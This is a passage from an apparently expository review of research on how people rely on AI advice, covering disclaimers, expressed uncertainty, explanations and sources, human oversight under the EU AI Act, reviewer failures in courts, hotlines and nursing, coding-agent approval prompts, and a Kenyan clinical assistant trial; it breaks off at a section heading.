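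Participants answered 36% of the LSAT questions correctly on their own and 46% after seeing the model's advice. They would have scored 50% by accepting every piece of advice, and 62% if they had always known whether to trust the model or themselves. None of the measures closed much of the gap between 46% and 62%.

### Telling people that the system is unsure

A disclaimer that appears on every answer can't help people tell good answers from bad ones, but an expression of doubt could, if the system expresses more doubt when it is wrong. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which examined trivia questions, people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". They relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% of those that began "I'm pretty certain it's". All these percentages are multiples of four, which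 suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences may not hold up, though the gap between 4% and 96% is far too large to be due to chance.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, studied expressions of doubt in a more realistic setting. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were right for half the questions. The answers shown to the first of these groups expressed no doubt. Half of those shown to the second expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."), and half of those shown to the third expressed it impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

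When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people had less confidence in it, were less likely to agree with it, and gave more correct answers. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy improved because people overrelied on the system less, although some overreliance remained. Impersonal expressions of doubt had weaker effects that were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two versions may be due to chance.

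The doubts appeared on right and wrong answers alike, so they didn't indicate which answers to distrust. They could still improve accuracy because the system was wrong so often and participants could look elsewhere. If the same phrases were attached at random to the answers of a system that is nearly always right, they would mostly make people doubt correct answers. An expression of doubt must be *calibrated* to do better than a disclaimer, meaning that about 70% of the answers a system gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which language models were overconfident or expressed their confidence in ways that didn't match their accuracy.

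### Why explanations persuade and sources can help

A year later, a team that included some of the same researchers tested explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional system called Theta. The answer was right or wrong, with or without a paragraph of explanation, and with or without links to three sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations.

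The first two columns of figures below are the experiment's results. The others are calculated from those results and show the share of correct answers to expect when Theta is right half the time, as in the experiment, and when it is right 90% of the time.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct if Theta is right 50% of the time | Correct if Theta is right 90% of the time |
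|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. If Theta is wrong half the time, sources alone give the best result. With a more accurate system, explanations look much better, because the system's answer is usually right. The figures in the last column rest on the untested assumption that people would react to a more accurate system in the same way, but they show that a ranking of designs from one experiment may not apply to a product with a different error rate.

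Participants agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, even when the answers were shown on their own, because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Many participants who agreed with a wrong answer probably believed it already, so the 78.2% overstates how many people Theta misled. The differences between the rows are more reliable than the percentages themselves.

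Participants rated how well the explanations justified the answers, giving an average of 5.51 out of 7 for wrong answers and 5.52 for right ones. They could not tell the two apart, because a language model can argue fluently for a wrong answer as well as a right one. They were also less likely to want to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer when it came with an explanation (28%, compared with 65% without one). *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people deal with false AI output, suggests that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate, whereas a source reduces the effort of checking it.

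This difference in effort explains much of why research on explanations has mixed results. An explanation helps when checking it takes less effort than solving the problem alone. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which a reader can quickly see is about half. When a wrong explanation contradicted itself, 70% of participants agreed with the answer, compared with 83% when the wrong explanation was consistent. The comparison rests on only three contradictory explanations, and 70% is still high. If an explanation has no such contradiction and the reader doesn't know the subject, the reader can judge only how convincing it sounds.

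Sources make answers easier to check, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links and ignored them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The sources were also real and mostly accurate. Links to irrelevant or invented pages might lead more people to accept wrong answers, since some participants said that just seeing sources made an answer more credible.

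Asking the same system again is a poor substitute for checking a source. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and invited them to question its answers with follow-up prompts. The final answer changed in only 3 of 47 cases. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors in a chatbot's answers while 77 people solved quizzes, summarised an article and planned a trip. Those who relied on it most sometimes hesitated over an error and asked about it, then accepted it anyway. They also copied whole sections at once, while the more careful participants read the task first and edited what they pasted. The researchers set time limits that made the chatbot hard to do without, which probably increased overreliance.

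### Making people think before they see the advice

If people don't engage with an explanation, a designer can try to force them to. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed *cognitive forcing* from medicine, where checklists and pauses interrupt a doctor's first impression. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

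Some participants immediately saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and some of these also saw the AI's confidence as a percentage when that confidence was low. Others had to decide before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice, had to click to see it, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. Another condition had no AI.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time. Forcing people to think reduced this to 48% and raised correct choices from 8% to 27%, still below the 49% that people achieved on the same questions without AI. Showing the AI's confidence as a percentage, which many guidelines recommend, made no significant difference when added to an explanation.

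Across all the questions, though, forcing people to think did not make them noticeably more accurate. They identified the right ingredient 57% of the time, compared with 56% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. They did much better when the AI was wrong, but the published averages imply that they did slightly worse when it was right, scoring about 67% compared with 72%. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out at this study's AI error rate of one in four.

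People found the forcing designs more complex. Across the experiment, the more someone liked and trusted a version of the system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. A company that chose a design by asking users which they preferred would probably pick one that did little to help them catch errors. On the harder task of choosing both the ingredient to replace and its best replacement, the forcing designs significantly improved results when the AI was wrong only for people who enjoy demanding mental work.

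Bo and colleagues had everyone in their experiment answer alone before seeing advice, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing. This may have already reduced overreliance, leaving less for their disclaimer and highlighting to remove than in an ordinary chatbot, where people often ask before thinking about the question.

### What hundreds of experiments show together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare tests with different scales, it expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

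People working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The combination outperformed the better of the two when that was the human, and did worse when it was the AI. In one set of experiments, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. With photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

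One paper found that explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference to performance. It suggests that researchers pay less attention to these features and more to which tasks people and AI should each do.

This is important evidence against expecting much from explanations and confidence displays in general, but the experiments' results varied greatly, and an average of zero can hide opposing effects. Explanations might help when checking is easy and mislead when it's hard. They might also reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, and these changes would offset each other in overall performance. The experiments with explanations also differed in other ways from those without, so the comparison between them is not randomised.

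In the same team's newer analysis, unlike the earlier one, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to search for experiments on generative AI, read the papers and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

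This may mean that explanations from modern language models are more useful, but the same result would appear if they were only more persuasive. When the AI is usually better than the person, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their scores, even if it makes them no better at spotting errors. Vaccaro and colleagues report no matching link between explanations and performance relative to the better of the person or the AI alone, which is the harder test. They describe these comparisons as exploratory, and they checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

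### Clarifying questions and real conversations

Microsoft's guidelines advise a system to scale back its services when it is unsure of the user's goals. Asking the user is one natural way to resolve that doubt, but *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that it can make people less careful. In the study, 180 people planned everyday tasks, such as buying a smart lock that someone could install within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person then received one plan that met every stated requirement and two that each broke one, for example by allowing two weeks to install the lock.

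Participants who had answered the assistant's questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading each plan, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted more of the faulty plans unchanged (52% vs. 39%) and more of the sound ones (76% vs. 61%). They also felt better understood and more satisfied. Part of this is reasonable, since the questions produced plans that suited them better. But they accepted 60% of the faulty plans when the mistake concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned something else. They seem to have taken a question about a topic, such as installation, as a sign that the assistant had got that topic right.

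Experiments like this one show what a measure causes, though under conditions the researchers arranged. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) instead studied 489,283 exchanges from real chatbot conversations that users had shared or donated up to October 2025. They used a language model to classify the user's next message after each answer. When an answer contained a claim the user could check, users asked for support or disputed the claim in 29% of replies and carried on in the rest.

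Users scrutinized answers slightly more when the chatbot expressed uncertainty. Relative to simply accepting the answer, requests for support were about 10% more common and challenges 4% more common. Both were also more common after disclaimers. These links are hard to interpret because a chatbot probably hedges more on difficult or disputed questions, where users would question the answer anyway. The records also don't show whether an answer was right or whether the user checked it on another website. The user's purpose and the stage of the conversation together predicted the reply better than the features of the answer did, but neither set of factors predicted it well.

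The conversations also suggest that links, the measure with the best experimental results, were rare in practice. Nearly a third of the answers seemed to appeal to an outside authority, such as "research" or "experts", but only 1.3% contained a web address. The software that detected these appeals made many mistakes, and some links may have disappeared when users exported their conversations. After allowing for the false detections, Biswas and Lin estimate that such appeals outnumbered web addresses by at least ten to one.

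### Paid participants, artificial tasks and older models

Most of these participants were unfamiliar with the task and answered for a small fee. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, the average bonus for correct answers was seven cents, which gave people little reason to check the advice. Someone choosing a treatment for a sick child would presumably try harder, and a measure that makes checking easier might help that person more. But people who know they are in an experiment may also suspect a trick and be more cautious than they are at home. In AutoAnalysis, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other people did, which suggests that the choice of participants matters. Professionals who review AI output for their job differ from both groups because they have training and a duty to find mistakes.

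The experiments are also short, which probably makes disclaimers in particular look more effective than they would be in regular use. Participants who see a warning for the first time, on four or eight questions, may well read it, but Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a warning that appears every day on answers that are mostly fine. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. They cite an experiment in which a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how readily medical students took its diagnostic advice. But in another experiment, specific descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task.

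Buçinca and colleagues simulated their AI, and the experiments by Bo and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues used models or invented answers from 2024 or earlier, with error rates set by the researchers. People's reluctance to check a fluent answer is unlikely to have changed much since then, but newer models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. A disclaimer is therefore more likely to make people doubt a correct answer. In the invented example, if the system were right on 98 questions out of 100 and people reacted to the disclaimer as before, the disclaimer would reduce their correct answers from 93.4 to 86.2. A signal that singled out the two wrong answers would avoid that loss, but the system would have to recognise its own errors to produce it.

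## Does having a person check the AI catch its mistakes?

When a system can't flag its own errors, the usual safeguard is a trained person who checks its output.

### What the rules ask for

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system safely with a button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of *automation bias*, the Act's term for the tendency to rely too much on a system. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this second check for police, border and asylum authorities.

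The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the supplier's instructions to give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. This is a stricter version of Microsoft's rule about making clear how well a system works. But the instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, and the employee overseeing the system may never read them. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. None of the three articles sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that an overseer should catch.

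Articles 13 and 14 are among the high-risk rules that don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, including for systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives as one reason for the delay that the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadline for the technical standards companies can follow to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published one of these standards, on quality management. So nobody can yet measure whether Article 14 reduces harm, and the evidence comes from similar arrangements elsewhere.

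### The case against relying on a reviewer

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world, and argues that people can't reliably do what these documents assign to them. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, but an agency can get around such a rule by having a clerk approve everything. Another 14 stress that a person keeps discretion over the final decision, and seven call for human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word.

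Discretion helps only if people use it in the right cases, and Green collects evidence that they often don't. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly depart from risk scores, but often to jail defendants the algorithm recommended releasing, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green also cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the output. This is a problem for Article 14, since an overseer can be aware of automation bias and still succumb to it.

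Green attributes much of the difficulty to a mismatch that automation researchers have known about since the 1980s. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to judge when its predictions are wrong, which is harder than predicting the outcome themselves.

If review doesn't work, requiring it can do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. Green's main example is a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of rearrest. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult it as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. The court upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it has to be good enough to justify its influence.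 Human review can also shift blame from the system to the people using it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green's evidence shows that reviewers are unreliable, but an unreliable reviewer can still be useful. Someone who catches a third of a system's errors and rejects few of its good outputs prevents some harm, though nobody should treat their review as a guarantee. Some of the studies also count an override as a mistake because it made a prediction less accurate, even though a judge may have had good reasons that the algorithm doesn't take into account. Green's argument about false assurance is harder to answer. If the promise of human review persuades an agency to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected, people may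 be worse off even with a fairly good reviewer. Green supports this with statements by courts, agencies and vendors defending their systems, but doesn't measure how often agencies adopt systems for this reason.

### A software fault on a child-welfare hotline

The strongest evidence in favour of human review comes from a software error in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse the county should investigate. From August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from county records. For the cases with the highest predicted risk that a child would have to leave home, the software recommended a "mandatory" investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case. Some scores were wrong because the software mistakenly filled in zeros for some facts about families.

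De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the score each case should have had and compared it with the score screeners saw. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners ordered an investigation almost 60% of the time when the score was too low and about 30% of the time otherwise. Their decisions to investigate the underestimated cases were usually right, as social workers opened a case after more than half of these investigations, compared with 15% of the other investigations in this group.

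Screeners were less successful at overruling scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the cases that the software marked as mandatory and 57% of those it had marked by mistake, although what the caller said may have justified some of the investigations in the second group. The need for a supervisor's approval probably contributed, because it made a high score harder to overrule than a low one.

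The screeners may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. Someone who had just heard an alarming call and read the family's file would have ordered an investigation whatever the score. So the study is better evidence that screeners still used other information when they had a score than that people can detect a faulty one. The screeners did pay attention to the tool, since the share of the highest-risk cases they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after they began using it.

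De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons for the good result. Screeners could still look up the correct facts in the original records, and they had learnt to do the job before the tool existed. Staff who train with the score from their first day might do worse. The researchers also couldn't assign faulty scores at random, and they measured decisions to investigate, not injuries to children. Green mentions the Allegheny result as an exception to the general pattern.

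### Nursing students and misleading predictions

In an experiment at Ohio State University, which Morey, Rayo and Woods published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, participants also had independent information, but it protected them much less. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten patients from their vital signs, laboratory results and other data. In some conditions they also saw an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, notes that highlighted relevant data, or both. They rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10, and did well if they were more concerned about the real emergencies.

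*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate. They did 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. The percentages are relative to how well participants could tell emergencies from other cases without AI, so a loss of 100% means that they could no longer tell them apart. A larger loss means that they worried more about patients who weren't emergencies than about those who were.

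These figures don't show that the tool was harmful overall. If every prediction were either very accurate or very misleading, average performance would fall only if more than about a third were misleading. A hospital's nurses could therefore do better on average with the tool while a few patients received much worse care than they would have without it.

Some of the damage looks avoidable. Without AI, participants easily handled some of the cases the algorithm struggled with, but they lost that advantage when they saw its prediction. Adding the highlighted notes to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the data in them didn't support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". A less conspicuous display might have influenced participants less. Asking for their rating before showing the prediction might also have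 reduced its influence, as this approach reduced overreliance in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues.

Most of the participants were undergraduates, and only 12 were licensed nurses, too few to show whether experience helps people catch the AI's mistakes. The participants also worked from a screen and couldn't go to the bedside, where a nurse might notice that a supposedly low-risk patient looks ill. The hotline screeners had both experience and a source of information outside the software, which may be why they did better.

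### Bias that no single case reveals

Discrimination is especially hard for a person to catch when checking one decision at a time. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a biased one. Participants followed the recommendations in 55% of cases, whether the AI was fair or biased. Making the AI fair reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

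These overseers rejected nearly half of the advice. Green describes official guidance that treats a decision as fully automated if the human reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often, and these participants would probably have passed that test. But they rejected advice no more often when it was biased, so their review offered no protection against the bias.

An AI's recommendation to refuse one woman a loan can look reasonable, and the bias may become visible only when someone compares hundreds of decisions about women and men. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correcting single outputs in real time from "systemic oversight", which includes looking for patterns in data gathered over days or weeks. An auditor reviewing many past decisions may therefore find discrimination more easily than a loan officer reviewing one application.

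### Approval prompts in coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that plan and carry out programming tasks, and many ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. These approval prompts apply the common advice to keep users in control. They can work when an action is easy to recognise and impossible to undo, such as deleting a database. They help less when the command looks routine but the danger is in the several hundred lines of new code it will run.

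A company can count how often its users approve these requests, but the approval rate is a poor measure of safety. Suppose that 99 requests in 100 are harmless. A developer who refuses every harmful request would approve 99% of requests, only one percentage point less than a developer who approves everything. To evaluate the approval prompts, someone would have to identify the harmful requests independently and count how many of them users refused.

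In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) studied how developers oversee these agents at work. They interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits before giving the agent a task, agreed a plan with it, watched it work, and reviewed the finished code. Reviewing was difficult, and some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

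This shortcut is understandable but risky. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research that found AI-written fixes that passed their tests but still didn't work. A test is also weaker evidence if the agent that wrote the code wrote the test too, because it could misunderstand the task in both. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Their interviews didn't measure how many errors got through, but the participants were experienced and mostly worked at a company with ample resources, so other users would probably struggle more.

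### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People gradually stop responding to a signal that repeatedly turns out to mean nothing, which psychologists call *habituation*. A developer who has approved 200 harmless commands may approve the next one before reading it. This is partly sensible, because careful reading takes time and the developer has never found a problem by doing it. A doctor who reviews a long run of correct reports develops the same habit.

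When mistakes are rare, people also expect to find fewer of them. In laboratory versions of airport baggage screening, people miss a larger share of weapons when few bags contain one. A reviewer who expects the next output to be fine needs stronger evidence to reject it, and gets little practice at recognising errors. Drivers who supervise automated steering face the same problem with much less time to react.

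The effect on safety is not obvious. In an invented example, the reviewer starts by catching 60% of wrong outputs and mistakenly rejecting 5% of good ones. A less watchful reviewer catches 30% of wrong outputs and rejects 1% of good ones.

| Situation | Outputs | Wrong outputs | Caught | Missed | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System is wrong 10% of the time | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 45 |
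| System is wrong 1% of the time, reviewer equally watchful | 1,000 | 10 | 6 | 4 | about 50 |
| System is wrong 1% of the time, reviewer less watchful | 1,000 | 10 | 3 | 7 | about 10 |
| Same as above, with ten times as many outputs | 10,000 | 100 | 30 | 70 | about 99 |

With the less accurate system, most of the reviewer's objections are correct. When the system improves, an equally watchful reviewer raises about eight mistaken objections for every error caught, and will naturally start to object less. Even so, fewer errors get through, because the system makes fewer. Improvement becomes dangerous when an organisation responds by giving the system far more work, as in the last row, or by using it for decisions where a single error does more damage.

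Better models therefore weaken the case for asking a person to approve every action, though they don't make human review pointless. Prompts that appear only before irreversible or unusual actions would interrupt people less, and a larger share of them would flag real problems. But the designer must know in advance which actions are dangerous, and users may assume an action is safe because no prompt appeared.

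### When a reviewer has a real chance

Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less frequent and less severe. Few organisations measure this, but the studies give some indication of what conditions a reviewer needs.

The simplest constraint is time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 exam answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades, and both could be good uses of limited time. Some also liked to focus on answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which would make the job more pleasant but might not help them find the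 errors.

A reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the system, as the hotline screeners had. The Ohio State experiment suggests that this information isn't enough if a prominent prediction appears beside it. One remedy is to ask people to record their own judgement before they see the prediction. Another is to have the software check a decision the person has already made, as an AI assistant did in a trial in Kenyan clinics.

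An override button alone does not give people authority over an AI. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. An employee who must justify every override in writing, but not every agreement, has a reason to agree with the AI. Green lists written justifications and supervisors' approval among the measures that need testing, since they might discourage both careless and correct overrides. Employers' priorities also matter. In interviews after the hiring and lending experiment, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and a better interface is unlikely to change that.

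Feedback is the condition that organisations most easily neglect. A manager who rejects a job applicant never finds out how well that person would have done, and a reviewer who misses an error may not hear about it for months, if at all. Article 26 requires organisations to keep the automatic logs they control from high-risk systems for at least six months, so many will have some of the data needed to compare reviewers' decisions with what happened later. They could also insert known errors into the work at random and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. If the planted errors resemble real ones, this would give reviewers practice at spotting rare errors and give the organisation an estimate of how many get through.

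An organisation can do much of this testing before it introduces a system. Morey, Rayo and Woods recommend testing people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, badly and somewhere in between, and reporting the results separately so that a good average doesn't obscure the failures. Green would require government agencies to publish evidence that their proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before they use an algorithm.

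## Does a well-designed clinical assistant lead to fewer harmed patients?

Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, built an AI assistant with many of the features that design guidelines recommend. Researchers evaluated it twice in ordinary use, first by counting clinicians' errors and then by following up patients. The assistant clearly reduced errors, but nobody has shown that it made patients healthier.

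### From a button to a background check

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma in medicine and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In 2024 Penda added the first version of AI Consult to its electronic patient records, a button that sent an officer's notes to an OpenAI language model for comment. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Officers mostly used it for difficult cases. Obong'o and colleagues warn that overconfident clinicians, who most need advice, won't ask for it.

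Of the officers' ratings of the advice, 99.5% were positive. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians who reviewed 1,469 cases also thought most of the advice was good, but they found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 cases (7.8%). In 67 of these, the officer's final notes included at least part of the harmful advice, though follow-up found no patient who was harmed by it. In 62% of all the cases, officers changed nothing in response to the advice.

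In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that checks every visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes this version. The software sends the notes to the model whenever the officer finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the medication. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A serious concern brings up a red pop-up. The officer must acknowledge it before continuing but can still leave the decision unchanged.

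Many of these features match advice in the published guidelines:

| Feature of AI Consult | Matching advice |
|---|---|
| Checks the notes as the officer finishes each section | Time services to suit the user's task (Microsoft) |
| Interrupts only for red alerts | Weigh the stakes of a situation against the risk of error (Google) |
| Gives a reason and suggests an action | Make clear why the system did what it did (Microsoft) |
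| Lets the officer close an alert and change nothing | Make the system easy to dismiss (Microsoft); let a person override it (EU AI Act) |
| Has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons | Invite feedback (Microsoft) |
| Takes account of Kenyan treatment guidelines and Penda's own procedures | Show information relevant to the user's task (Microsoft) |

The officer also makes a decision before the software comments on it, which should reduce overreliance. Guidelines commonly recommend showing users how often the advice is wrong. The interface that Korom et al. describe doesn't seem to do this, although colleagues explained the tool's limitations to officers in person.

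Penda worked out the details by testing the tool with its officers. An early design checked the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Before Penda added the green tick, officers would wait in case an alert was coming. Red alerts about gaps in the patient's history appeared so often that Penda relaxed the threshold. Designers following a general rule about timing would have known to look for problems like these, but not how to solve them.

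### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its officers in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, though the two groups in their paper add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

After a month to get used to AI Consult, officers who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Both confidence intervals, the ranges of effects that fit the data reasonably well, exclude zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either result. Officers with AI Consult also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in ordering tests.

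The published figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. They applied a demanding standard, and when two of them rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance. This disagreement shouldn't favour either group, because the physicians didn't know which visits had used the tool.

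A more serious concern is that the reviewers could judge only what the officer had written down. An officer who asked the right question but didn't record the answer would appear to have made an error. By the end of the study, officers with the tool typically wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where fuller notes would help most. Some of the reduction in errors may therefore reflect better records rather than better care. OpenAI, which supplied the model, also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

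### Unresolved alerts and two deaths

The new interface had little effect at first. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. In the early weeks, this was 35–40% in both groups, even though the software only recorded the alerts for officers without the tool and never showed them.

Penda then made the software faster and more reliable, and its managers began to promote it by telling officers how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues', coaching them individually, and praising those who used the tool well. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. In the first month, the tool had reduced treatment errors by only 4% and diagnostic errors by 6%, neither of which was statistically significant.

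The later improvement can't be credited to the interface alone, because Penda fixed the software and introduced the coaching at about the same time. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) attributes the slow start partly to officers not realising how important red alerts were. Ranking officers by unresolved alerts could also encourage them to write whatever turns the alert yellow or green, so a falling rate of unresolved alerts is weaker evidence of better care than the physicians' ratings.

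Red alerts were also more common than one would expect from a tool that interrupts only for serious concerns. When the study began, the first check of at least one part of the notes was red in about 45% of visits. This fell to 35% among officers with the tool, perhaps because they had learnt to avoid common mistakes, but some still complained of too many alerts.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven about patients whose officers had the tool and five about other patients. One patient died in each group. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing an officer without the tool. The software had recorded several red alerts, but the officer couldn't see them. The patient who died in the other group was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The tool produced several red alerts that recommended checking the child's breathing again and giving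 oxygen, but nobody knows whether the officer saw them, because red alerts didn't appear reliably in the early weeks.

Korom and colleagues judge that correct use of AI Consult could have prevented both deaths. In two other cases in the group with the tool, acting on an alert would probably have prevented or reduced harm. In three more, the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative. They found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

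These reviews are informative but easy to overinterpret, because the reviewers knew how each case had ended. Red alerts also appeared in nearly half of all visits, so many patients who recovered had one too. The content of the alerts is better evidence than their presence, since advice to give oxygen to a child with low oxygen is specific and urgent. But an alert can only help if it appears and the officer acts on it.

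Korom and colleagues also report that about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients by phone. Patients' own judgement of their care can also be misleading. Those who received inappropriate medication were less likely to go elsewhere for care than those who received only appropriate medication (8% vs. 12%), presumably because some of them wanted the drugs they didn't need.

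### The trial that followed patients

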